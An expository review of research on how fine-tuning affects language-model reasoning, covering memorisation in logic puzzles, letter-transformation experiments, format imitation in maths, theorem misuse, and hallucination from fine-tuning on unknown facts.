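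A model can get a positive score without memorising anything. If it had a 0.5 probability of solving each puzzle, original or altered, it would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest score that this kind of random error can produce. The score can also rise while a model becomes more robust. Suppose that, out of 100 puzzles, a model solves 20 early in training but fails 16 of those when they are altered, and later solves 90 but fails 45 of those when they are altered. Its score rises from 0.16 to 0.45, although the share of solved puzzles that it fails after alteration falls from 80 to 50 per cent.

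### Memorising and improving at the same time

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They trained separate copies for each number of inhabitants from two to eight, usually on 1,000 puzzles. They trained some copies on only the answers and others on reasoning chains written by a program that assumes a role for one person at a time and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction.

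GPT-4o-mini learned to solve nearly all its training puzzles, whether it trained on answers or reasoning chains. Llama3-8B did well on the smaller puzzles when it trained on answers but struggled with the chains, perhaps because 1,000 examples were too few for a model of its capacity. The memorisation score reached about 0.5 on eight-person training puzzles, well above what unreliability alone would explain. It was generally higher for harder puzzles, and higher for Llama3-8B than for GPT-4o-mini. Changing the names or the order of statements reduced performance less than changing the logic, but these changes are an easier test because the memorised answer is still correct.

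One alteration, closely resembling the changed card values, swaps the roles so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and Llama3-8B's memorisation score was about 0.8. The models apparently went on treating knights as truthful despite the stated rule, which is rule overfitting. Fine-tuning may not be the only cause, though. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models already associated knights with good character.

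Accuracy on unseen puzzles also rose, and models trained on puzzles of one size usually improved on other sizes. After training on the answers alone to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini solved 52 per cent of new eight-person puzzles, up from about 1 per cent. Guessing would solve one puzzle in 256, and there are roughly 10²⁴ possible puzzles of this size, so the model cannot have been recalling stored answers. It also solved about 90 per cent of four- and five-person puzzles. Training on reasoning chains generally gave still better results.

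Memorisation and performance on unseen puzzles therefore rose together. The memorisation score rose because the models were solving many more training puzzles, as in the invented example above. Over the same training period, the share of solved training puzzles that the models lost after alteration fell. Xie and colleagues found that a model can store answers and learn a method during the same training, but they did not show that storing the answers helps it learn the method.

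To look for a method inside Llama3-8B, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell true from false claims about a puzzle using the model's internal activations. In the middle layers of the fine-tuned models, it was almost perfect. They tested it on the same 400 claims used to fit it, which inflates accuracy. Even so, it did worse with the original model's activations, usually scoring below 90 per cent. Fine-tuning on answers alone had evidently made the truth of a claim easier to read from the model's activations.

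Later studies separate memorisation from improvement more clearly. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a training method with an adjustable pressure to memorise. Accuracy on unseen items was about the same at the lowest and highest settings, so the gains Xie and colleagues saw probably came from the additional training, not from memorising. *Logic-RL* (2025) uses Xie and colleagues' memorisation score to compare two ways of training on these puzzles. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers raised the score quickly but improved accuracy on unseen puzzles only slightly. Reinforcement learning improved that accuracy much more, while the score barely rose and sometimes fell.

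Fine-tuning can also damage a model without lowering its accuracy on new problems. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that test accuracy can hold steady during fine-tuning while perplexity on the test set, a measure of how improbable the model finds the correct text, rises rapidly. Models in this state were less robust, performed worse out of distribution and were less well calibrated. A developer who tracked only accuracy would miss these problems, of which poor calibration matters most for hallucination.

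Training on chains also caused a failure that training on answers alone did not. GPT-4o-mini, trained on the chains for 10,000 eight-person puzzles, did poorly on two-person puzzles. In a printed example, it assumes that both inhabitants are knights and finds no contradiction, which solves the puzzle. It then keeps repeating that there is no contradiction in one claim or the other and never reaches a conclusion. No chain in its training had ended after two people.

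### Two operations on four letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues studied this dependence on the form of the training problems in a much simpler setting in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), which appeared in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026. To prevent interference from pretraining, they trained models from scratch to transform short strings of letters. One operation, here called "rotate", replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, continuing from A after Z. Another, "shift", moves the first letter to the end. A typical problem gives the string APPL and the instructions "rotate, shift". The model has to write the intermediate string NCCY, which is the reasoning chain, and then the answer CCYN.

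The models were right every time on the combinations seen in training. The table gives their results on combinations missing from the training data. Another operation, "reverse", writes the string backwards.

| Trained on | Tested on | Chain correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
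| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| shift–reverse | reverse–shift | 0% | 0% |

In rotate–rotate, each operation moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY and then APPL again. The correct chain is therefore NCCY, and the correct answer is APPL. According to Zhao and colleagues, the models copied the closest combination they knew, rotate–shift, which also gives NCCY but then the wrong answer, CCYN. Their chain matches the correct one because both combinations begin with the same operation.

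In that training set, every problem whose first instruction was a rotation had a shift as its second. As with the jacket discounts, the examples therefore fitted two rules equally well: carry out whatever the second instruction is, or always follow a rotation with a shift.

The shift–rotate test had the opposite result, correct answers with wrong chains. The order of the two operations doesn't affect the final string, so a model that always rotates first writes NCCY instead of PPLA as its intermediate step but still ends at CCYN. Anyone who checked only the answers would conclude that the model had generalised. When Zhao and colleagues used reversal, where the order of operations does matter, the correct answers disappeared too.

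Sometimes the chain openly contradicts the prompt. A model trained only on rotate–shift was given the string HUSP and told to rotate it twice. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first rotation, but then named the second operation as a shift and answered HFCU instead of HUSP. Like the model that recorded the jack as 10, it misstated the problem without indicating any uncertainty.

Some of the zeros that Zhao and colleagues report are not evidence about how the models reason. In two conditions, the models trained only on problems with one operation and were then tested with the label of another, which they had never seen. They could not have learned from training what that label meant.

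Changing the number of letters or rotations caused failures that are harder to excuse. Models trained on four-letter strings got none of the strings with two, three, five or six letters right. Given the five letters IGLLQ, one model answered with four. Another model, trained only on problems with two rotations, was asked for a single rotation of AABD. It wrote some stray letters and the correct result, NNOQ, but then rotated a second time and answered AABD. Like GPT-4o-mini in the two-person puzzles, it reached the solution but kept going because its training examples had always been longer.

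The models had failed on new combinations, but they quickly learned a missing combination when examples of it made up only about 0.015 per cent of the fine-tuning data. Zhao and colleagues call such fine-tuning a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar cases. One would also expect this result if the original data was consistent with two rules and a few examples were enough to decide between them. Their results do not settle which description is better. That would require testing the models on other combinations that were also missing from the additional data.

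They also offer a theorem, which bounds the expected loss on test problems:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2B · TV + B √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here R_train is the average loss on n training examples, B is the largest possible loss, and the bound is meant to hold with probability 1 − δ. TV, the total variation distance between the training and test problems, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Zhao and colleagues present this bound as the theoretical foundation for their view that reasoning works only near the training data. But an upper bound cannot show that a model will fail, and here it does not restrict the loss at all. The missing combinations never occur in training, so TV is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B, although the loss can never exceed B.

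### Whether the models were too small

Sean Goedecke objects on his website to drawing conclusions about reasoning from a model with about 600,000 parameters. Models in practical use have thousands of times as many, and a model that small may fail because it cannot represent the general procedure.

Zhao and colleagues also trained models with up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and found the same pattern. They then fine-tuned two large pretrained models, Llama3-8B and Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B-Instruct, on the letter problems. Both were perfect on the training combinations, but on new combinations of known operations, Llama3-8B got 8.52 per cent right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01 per cent. After training on problems with two operations, neither model could solve problems with one, and on problems with three they scored 0 and 0.26 per cent respectively.

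So size alone does not explain the failure. The remaining objection concerns the training. The two large models trained for 24,000 steps of 128 examples, about three million examples in all, all in the same rigid form. The labels for the operations were arbitrary, and both models answered these problems at random before fine-tuning, so knowledge from pretraining was of little use. The chains contained only a string and a label, with no explanation. Such training can evidently give even a large model a very narrow skill.

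The logic puzzles are evidence that models trained on varied solutions in ordinary language need not be as narrow as those trained on letter problems. GPT-4o-mini trained only on eight-person puzzles still solved most of those with four or five people. The puzzles used many different statements in ordinary English, whose meaning the model already knew. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered, but variety is a plausible explanation because varied prompts also reduced the failures in the card game. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their letter problems may not capture the richness of natural language, and that nobody outside the companies can measure how much a test question differs from a commercial model's training data. Their experiments are too narrow to support the general conclusion about reasoning in language models that their title suggests.

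### Chains with the wrong content

Xie and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on reasoning chains for logic puzzles that they had damaged in one of two ways. They either shuffled all the steps or replaced one step with a step from a different puzzle, adjusting the names to fit. Training on either version still raised accuracy on unseen puzzles, which suggests that the benefit of imitation doesn't depend entirely on seeing valid steps. One wrong step slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, and shuffling did more harm.

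Xie and colleagues also trained models on wrong answers without any reasoning chains, flipping the roles of at least one person in every puzzle. Llama3-8B still improved. They suggest that it learned from the people whose roles were left correct. One problem with this explanation is that the data contained more wrong roles than correct ones. The number of flipped roles was chosen at random between one and everybody, so an average of three roles were wrong in a five-person puzzle. Before this training, Llama3-8B solved almost no three-person puzzles, while guessing would solve one in eight, so part of its gain may have come from learning to give a complete answer in the required form. GPT-4o-mini was better at the puzzles to begin with, and it got worse, even at easier puzzles, when every training example had a wrong answer. It still improved when half the examples or fewer had wrong answers.

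Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, argue that most of what small models gain from imitation in mathematics comes from form. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ten worked solutions at a time, chosen to resemble the benchmark, after damaging the solutions in various ways. The figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Ten training examples | Accuracy | Change |
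|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.8% | |
| Correct solutions | 64.0% | +26.3 |
| Solutions with a wrong final answer | 62.6% | +24.8 |
| Steps in disrupted order | 52.4% | +14.6 |
| Solutions with garbled characters | 51.6% | +13.9 |
| Steps and solution that do not match | 46.7% | +9.0 |
| Final answers only | 8.3% | −29.5 |

Ten examples are too few to teach a model olympiad mathematics, so the gain from correct solutions must come mainly from abilities that the base model already had but did not use reliably. Five repetitions with different sets of ten gave nearly the same result. The last row also fits this explanation. Training on ten bare answers taught the model to reply at once, and without written steps it could no longer solve problems that it had solved before. Xie and colleagues saw gains from answers alone, but they used at least hundreds of examples, and their puzzles need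 only a short list of roles as output.

Mismatched solutions keep the step-by-step form, but training on them brings only a third of the gain that correct solutions bring, and on one benchmark, MATH-500, it leaves the model worse off than before. These results, from Yang and colleagues' own table, count against their further conclusion that the format matters more than the content. Training works almost as well when the final answer is wrong, but less well when the parts of a solution don't belong together.

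They also report that accuracy stopped improving beyond ten examples per source. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 62.4 to 65.3 per cent as the number of examples from each source went from two to ten, and it never exceeded 64.2 with larger sets of up to 2,500. They take this to mean that imitating the format soon reaches its limit. But all the training solutions came from one teacher model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which itself averages 66.8 per cent on those benchmarks. A model that scores this close to its teacher has little left to gain from copying it, whether it has learned only the format or something more.

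Ten examples did not work for every model. DeepSeek-Math-7B's average score on six benchmarks went from 9.9 to 10.2 per cent, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 3.6 to 11.2. The developers' own instruction-trained versions of these models reached 37.8 and 38.9 per cent, so longer training improved them in a way that ten formatted solutions could not. The largest Qwen models also gained little, perhaps because they already wrote this way. Format imitation is a good explanation for the sudden improvement of one capable family of small models, but Yang and colleagues did not show that it explains imitation training as a whole.

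With longer chains, the organisation of the steps again mattered more than the details. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on long solutions that include checking and backtracking. Wrong digits or wrong final answers in the training data did little harm, but inserting, deleting or shuffling whole steps did a lot. Order seems to matter less when a model only reads a finished chain. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models that received a chain with its ordinary language removed and its lines in arbitrary order still found the right answer 83 per cent of the time. Scrambling may do more harm in training because a model writing a chain has to produce each line from the ones before it, whereas a model extracting an answer can find the numbers anywhere in the text.

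Xie and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both judged their models by the final answers, so their accuracy figures don't measure how many false steps the models wrote along the way. Models trained on damaged chains are the most likely to write such steps. Right answers can come with invalid chains, as in the experiment by Puduppully and colleagues. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell makes the related point that training current reasoning models to write out their reasoning improves their results, but the text need not reflect what happens inside the model.

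## Theorems applied where their conditions do not hold

A theorem holds only under certain conditions, so a reader can check whether a solution uses it legitimately. Peng and colleagues argue in *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* that training models to imitate ordinary worked solutions teaches them what solutions look like but not when a theorem applies. They distinguish two errors. In premise oversight, the model uses a theorem without checking that its conditions hold. In conclusion misassignment, it applies the theorem's conclusion to the wrong object, such as the wrong angle or side. In both cases, the model cites a real theorem to support a false statement.

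### Two ways to misuse a theorem

If two sides of a triangle are 3 and 4 and the angle between them is 90 degrees, Pythagoras' theorem gives the third side as 5. If the angle is 60 degrees, the square of the third side is 9 + 16 − 2 × 3 × 4 × cos 60° = 13, so the side is about 3.6. A model that overlooks the theorem's requirement of a right angle still gives 5 in the second case.

Peng and colleagues test for this error by varying the angle and adding the misleading words "right angle". They measure P(Yes) − P(No), the model's probability of answering that the theorem applies minus its probability of answering that it does not. A model that checked the condition would score close to 1 at 90 degrees and close to −1 at any other angle, with or without the extra words. But adding the words raised the score at other angles too.

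The score can change a lot without changing the answer. A model that goes from −0.8 to −0.2 has become much less sure, but it still answers No. The probe also tests the model's judgement about the theorem, and a model could judge wrongly but calculate correctly in a full solution, or the reverse.

A tangent to a circle illustrates conclusion misassignment. The tangent is perpendicular to the radius at the point of contact. Suppose the circle has centre O and radius 3, the tangent touches it at A, and P is a point on the tangent 5 units from O. The right angle is at A, so PA² = 25 − 9 and PA = 4. If a model identifies the tangent and chooses the correct theorem but puts the right angle at O, it calculates PA² = 25 + 9 and gets about 5.8.

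Peng and colleagues give a harder example. In triangle ABC, AB = BC, and a line through A is parallel to BC. The line makes an angle of 124 degrees with AB on one side, and the problem asks for its angle x with AC on the other. Because the lines are parallel, the triangle's angle at B is also 124 degrees, which leaves 56 degrees for the angles at A and C. These two angles are equal because they lie opposite the equal sides, so each is 28 degrees. The angle x equals the angle at C, so x is also 28 degrees.

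After ordinary fine-tuning, the model labeled the triangle's angles at A and B "corresponding angles", set them equal and gave each 62 degrees, half of 124. That left 56 degrees for the third angle, which was its answer. Theorems about parallel lines imply that some angles in this figure are equal, but not these two.

Other researchers have found premise oversight in different kinds of models. Huang and colleagues altered competition problems so that the original method no longer worked, then inspected 20 errors by hand. They estimated that memorised techniques or assumptions caused 40 per cent of the errors of o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, and 25 per cent of those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI trained o1-mini with reinforcement learning, so the error is not confined to models that only imitate. When Huang and colleagues put the original problem and its solution in the prompt,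 some models followed that solution where it no longer applied, so an example in the prompt can cause the error without further training.

In research mathematics, models often introduce a false premise with a phrase that makes it sound established. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* audits eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model from 2025. One proof asserts that two probability measures are equivalent and calls this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The claim is false in the three-dimensional case the proof addresses, and the rest of the proof follows correctly from it. An automatic search for such phrases, with a second model judging each hit, found unjustified premises in four of the eight proofs. It missed the other four, where the model had used a theorem or formula in the wrong setting without such a phrase. Checking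 references would not have helped much either, since the audit confirmed no invented citations in any of the proofs.

Some of these errors are easier to detect in formal proofs, because a program can reject any step whose premises are missing. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) separately counts errors in which a model applies an inference rule to a formula it has neither assumed nor proved. Among stronger models, the first error in a failed proof was more often of this kind and less often a syntax error. But the numbers are small, and the checker stops at the first error, so a weaker model's syntax errors may hide its logical ones. The results therefore do not show that stronger models misuse rules more often.

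### Training on the theorem itself

Peng and colleagues address this problem by changing what the model imitates. They used a language model to extract the names of the theorems behind a set of worked solutions and then write a formal account of each theorem. Each account defines the theorem and its variables, lists its conditions, and includes at least two worked examples and one counterexample in which a condition fails. For Pythagoras' theorem, the account would require a right angle, identify c as the side opposite it, give the operation c² = a² + b², and show that the operation fails for the triangle with a 60-degree angle. Further examples combine several theorems into new ones. The student model trains on this material with the usual imitation loss, and never directly on the original problem–solution pairs.

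They compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After theorem training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.6 | 23.4 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.4 | 35.6 | 45.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.6 | 44.4 | 55.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning also lowered scores on GSM1K, a set of newly written grade-school problems in the style of GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 73.9 to 64.2 per cent and Mistral-7B from 39.9 to 26.7. With theorem training they reached 76.1 and 41.4, slightly above their original scores.

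Theorem training also helped some models solve geometry problems with diagrams, although the training used only text. On GeoQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, scored 49.5 per cent before fine-tuning, 38.8 after ordinary fine-tuning and 66.9 after theorem training. The corresponding scores for Gemma-3-4B were 23.2, 31.9 and 35.7. Theorem training of all layers did not improve the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, which scored 36.0, 34.6 and 35.5.

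### Other explanations for the gain

Theorem training clearly produced better scores than the ordinary training it was compared with. Peng and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that ordinary training fails because models memorise surface correlations instead of rules.

The models made these errors before the fine-tuning began, which makes it harder to blame the fine-tuning for them. In the parallel-line problem, the model before fine-tuning also called the angles at A and B corresponding and equal. It calculated the angle at A as 60 degrees, then two lines later stated that the same angle was given as 124, and it too answered 56. Ordinary fine-tuning failed to remove this mistake but did not create it. Pretraining alone can't be blamed either, because the Llama and Mistral models were instruction-tuned and had therefore already had some imitation training.

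Mistral-7B's results also fit the explanation poorly. After ordinary fine-tuning, its score rose by 3.8 points on MATH-500 but fell by 13.2 on GSM1K. GSM1K consists of grade-school word problems, which need arithmetic and careful reading but hardly any theorems. Overlooked premises of theorems are therefore unlikely to have caused the fall, and something more general must have deteriorated.

One possible cause is the length of the solutions. In the printed examples, the ordinarily fine-tuned model writes much less than the untuned one. On the equation (x − 3)³ + (x − 7)³ = (2x − 10)³, the untuned model takes 14 steps, while the fine-tuned model writes six short sentences, in which it makes a wrong substitution and then misuses a formula for sums of cubes. Both answers are wrong, but the short solution gives the model fewer chances to notice a mistake. *REL* (2024) found a similar change in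 GPT-4o mini, whose solutions became shorter as it was fine-tuned on more of the concise official solutions to a school competition. Fine-tuning on 100 fully worked human solutions raised its accuracy from 6.7 to 18.9 per cent, well above its accuracy after training on the concise ones.

The earlier experiments on format imitation suggest that wording alone can also matter. In *Shape of Thought*, a larger model paraphrased human-written solutions, with instructions to keep them correct and add no new details. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 17 to 20 per cent and Gemma-2-9B's from 30 to 37 per cent. A model also wrote Peng and colleagues' theorem accounts, so part of their advantage may come from wording that is easier for the student model to learn.

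The training settings could explain some of the damage. Lin et al. (2026), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, recommend a small learning rate, which changes the parameters less at each step, to limit the loss of general skills during specialised fine-tuning. If training on the ordinary solutions with a smaller learning rate did not lower the GSM1K score, the original fall would be little evidence that the solutions themselves caused it.

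The theorem data also contain definitions, conditions and counterexamples, added by a language model, that the ordinary solutions lack. The student model therefore gets more information as well as a different kind, and the main comparison does not separate the two. It would help to train one model on ordinary solutions that the same language model had rewritten at similar length, and another on solutions that name their theorems but do not explain them. *Learning Theorem Rationale for Improving the Mathematical Reasoning Capability* had already built data of roughly the second kind, with a problem, its theorems and its solution in each example. If training on the full explanations still gave better results than both, the explicit conditions would be a much more convincing cause.

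A model may give more correct answers while still misusing theorems. *Shape of Thought* examined by hand ten Gemma-2-27B solutions with correct answers and found that four were fundamentally flawed. An example that Peng and colleagues showcase has the same problem. Their theorem-trained model correctly answers 28 in the parallel-line problem, but its solution wrongly uses AB = BC to equate the angles at A and B, which are 28 and 124 degrees. The isosceles triangle theorem makes the angles at A and C equal, but the model's equation, 124 + x + x = 180, still gives the right value.

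In the cubic problem, the same model gives the correct roots, 3, 5 and 7. But its expansion of the right-hand side has 400x instead of 600x, and 5 is not a root of the equation it then writes, though its solution still includes 5 as a root. The answer cannot have come from the written steps. The model may have memorized it, since the problem is from a public collection. The other two printed successes are sound.

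Some of the training material contains these errors too. In one combined theorem that Peng and colleagues print, D is a point on side BC and the line BD is supposed to bisect the angle at B, which is impossible because BD runs along one side of that angle. The derivation then treats the angle at A as the bisected one, although the data was designed to prevent such misassigned conclusions. Another combined theorem applies the inscribed angle theorem, which requires two chords, to an angle formed by a chord and a tangent. The result is correct only because the tangent-chord theorem gives the same value. The language model was instructed to give explicit conditions and full justification, but it broke both requirements.

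The measured gains remain, but these examples weaken the claim that the gains come from learning to check conditions, because a student model that imitated this material perfectly would sometimes learn to skip the check.

### Whether feed-forward layers hold the rules

Peng and colleagues also investigated where in the model theorems are stored. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token's representation separately. Earlier work associates feed-forward layers with stored facts. To test whether the same is true of theorems, they used LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. They added these matrices either to all layers or only to the feed-forward layers.

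The two versions performed about equally well on average across six mathematics benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.8 per cent with all layers and 52.3 with feed-forward layers only, and Mistral-7B scored 35.5 and 35.4. On GeoQA, the version with only feed-forward layers did better. The larger Qwen model scored 69.7 per cent with feed-forward layers only and 66.9 with all layers, and the smaller scored 41.9 and 35.5. Peng and colleagues infer that reasoning rules are stored mainly in feed-forward layers.

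This comparison shows that changing the feed-forward layers is enough to get the improvement. Testing whether the attention layers could have produced it too would take a third run that trained only those layers. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes such runs on ordinary instruction-following and reasoning data. Feed-forward training again matched training all layers, and attention-only training did worse, even with about the same number of added parameters as feed-forward training (0.25 billion against 0.24 billion for Llama-3.1-8B). An attention-only run on the theorem data might well have done worse too, but because the same gap appears with ordinary data, it would be weak evidence of where the model stores theorems in particular.

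*Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (Shao and Wu, 2025) reached a nearly opposite conclusion from a similar experiment. Shao and Wu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 long reasoning chains with most of its parameters frozen. They trained the attention layers' output projection, the matrix that combines the results of attention, and the parameters that convert tokens into internal representations and back. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 83.6 to 89.0 per cent, close to the 90.6 that full training achieved. Without the output projection, it fell to 75.6. They concluded that this part of the attention layers is mainly responsible for reasoning, and they suspected that the feed-forward layers memorise the training examples. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the restricted model fell well short of full training, scoring 52.0 per cent against 59.1.

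Training can probably bring out the same behaviour by changing different parts of a model, so matching full training by changing only one part does not show that reasoning is stored there. If it did, reasoning would have to be mainly in the feed-forward layers and also mainly in the attention layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found direct evidence of this for facts. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and estimated which layers carried each fact by restoring internal representations after adding noise to the input. They then edited the facts at various layers. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well the edits worked, and knowing where a fact appeared to be stored raised this only to 94.8 per cent. The layer where editing a fact worked best therefore did not indicate where the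 model stored it, and the same may be true of theorems.

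## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

A demonstration answer to a factual question may contain something the model has never learned, whereas the models in the geometry problems had at least encountered the theorems they misused. Training still makes the model more likely to write that answer, even though only the demonstration's author knows it. The AI researcher Leo Gao argued in 2021 that this kind of imitation teaches a model to assert things without grounds. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg made closely related arguments in 2023, and a controlled test followed in 2024.

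### A demonstrator who knows more than the learner

Schulman gave his version in a talk on truthfulness, which the news site The Decoder reported. He treated a pretrained model as a store of connected facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads from the store. Suppose the training data includes the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". If that fact is already in the store, the model learns to answer from the store. Another example pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". If that fact is not in the store, the model learns to name a film even when it lacks the answer.

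Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, divides the second case further. The model may memorise this question and its answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. If it instead generalises from the example, as its developers want, it learns to make things up. Goldberg writes that the argument provably holds, but the post contains no proof, and only an experiment can show which of the two a model does.

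Readers of the post raised two good objections. The first was that fine-tuning all of a model's weights also changes its stored facts, much as pretraining does, and nobody says that pretraining teaches a model to lie. The second was that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, models trained by imitation hallucinated less than base models, and less than models that were then trained with reinforcement learning. A third reader replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning held only for the largest model. However, the InstructGPT figure measures made-up information in tasks such as summarising a supplied text, while Goldberg's argument concerns questions a model must answer from memory.

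### Two equally common answers

A hypothetical training set contains questions about where several thousand obscure Victorian novels were published. The answer is London for half of them and Edinburgh for the other half. Specialists who know each book write the demonstrations, so they answer "It came out in London" or "It came out in Edinburgh" and never add "probably". The model can produce answers in this form but has no information about these books.

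Let q be the probability that the learner gives to "London". Its average loss on that word is

−½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = ½, where it equals 0.69. A learner that always gave London a probability of 0.9 would have an average loss of 1.20, so the loss does penalise unjustified confidence in one city.

Training also penalises admitting doubt. If the learner gave the opening "I am not sure" a probability of 0.2, it would have at most 0.8 left for the opening that the specialists used, which would add at least 0.22 to its loss on every example. Training therefore removes the hedge. The learner that fits the data best names London half the time and Edinburgh half the time, always as confidently as if it had looked up the answer.

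The general form of the argument uses a variable h for whatever the expert knew and the learner does not. A learner that imitates perfectly gives the response y to the question x with probability

P(y | x) = Σ_h P(h | x) · P(y | x, h)

Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to picking h at random, according to how likely the learner finds each possibility, and then writing what an expert who had observed h would write. Robotics researchers call the resulting shortfall an imitation gap. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of research on training with privileged information, a student that imitates a teacher with extra information averages that information out, which provably leads to poor behaviour.

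Gao pointed out that h can be a skill rather than a fact. An expert who is good at mental arithmetic will use a calculator less often than a weaker learner should, even when both see the same problem. A learner that imitates the expert will use the calculator just as rarely and guess the answers it can't work out. This is the version of the argument that would apply to reasoning chains, whose writers leave out steps they find obvious.

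### Calibrated probabilities and uncalibrated sentences

The learner's token probabilities in this example are perfectly calibrated, since it gives London a probability of 0.5 and half of the books were published there. But a single answer is an unqualified statement. A reader would have to inspect the probabilities or ask the question many times to find out that the learner was guessing.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered directly. Where 70 per cent of the samples agreed, the shared answer was right about 70 per cent of the time. The explanation is that a model which was 70 per cent confident but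 only 60 per cent accurate could lower its loss with a simple adjustment, which training on the next-token loss should already have made.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss, so it should preserve this calibration. In the one model family where Nakkiran and colleagues could compare the stages, the base model and the imitation-trained model were better calibrated than a version trained further on people's preferences between pairs of responses. But *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions and finds that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 per cent and calibration error by 13.1 per cent. Instruction-tuned models have usually had preference training too, so imitation may not be the cause. Still, the calibration argument assumes that the model fits new questions about as well as it could, which may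 not hold after dozens of passes over a small training set.

Adding demonstrations that say "I don't know" to reduce hallucination can train a model to withhold information it has, because people write them based on the limits of their own knowledge. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (Wee and Baghdadi, 2024) gives the example of someone who does not know who succeeded Joe Biden as president and writes "I don't know", although the model has the answer. Goldberg adds that a model may learn a cruder rule than the intended one, such as refusing all questions about people.

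Schulman thought that imitation can teach a model the phrases for expressing doubt, but that only reinforcement learning can teach it when to use them. Goldberg agrees but adds that reinforcement learning can't reinforce "I don't know" if the model never writes it. He suggests starting with some imitation, then giving correct answers a high reward, abstentions a fairly low one and wrong answers a strongly negative one.

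### Four degrees of knowledge

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the original test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, on short questions about facts from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who someone is married to. To establish what the model already knew, they first asked it each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they recorded 16 random samples and the greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at every step. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the questions into four categories.

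| Category | The base model's answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never right, a sample sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
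| Unknown | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The categories are approximate, but the Unknown label was reliable. Even after fine-tuning, no model got more than 3.2 per cent of the Unknown test questions right.

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different proportions of Unknown examples. The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy up to that point. After 50 passes, when the model had learned all the examples, accuracy was much lower because of the Unknown ones.

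A linear regression over all the training sets and stages summarises the pattern:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (Unknown examples learned / all examples)

The formula accounts for 86 per cent of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86). For a training set that is half known and half Unknown, it gives an accuracy of 39.8 per cent when the model has learned nine tenths of the known examples and one tenth of the Unknown ones, and 36.4 per cent when the model has learned them all. For kinds of question absent from training, the coefficients were smaller (+3.2 and −3.0, from a base of 36.2) but had the same signs, so learning the locations of unfamiliar places also made the model worse at saying who founded a company.

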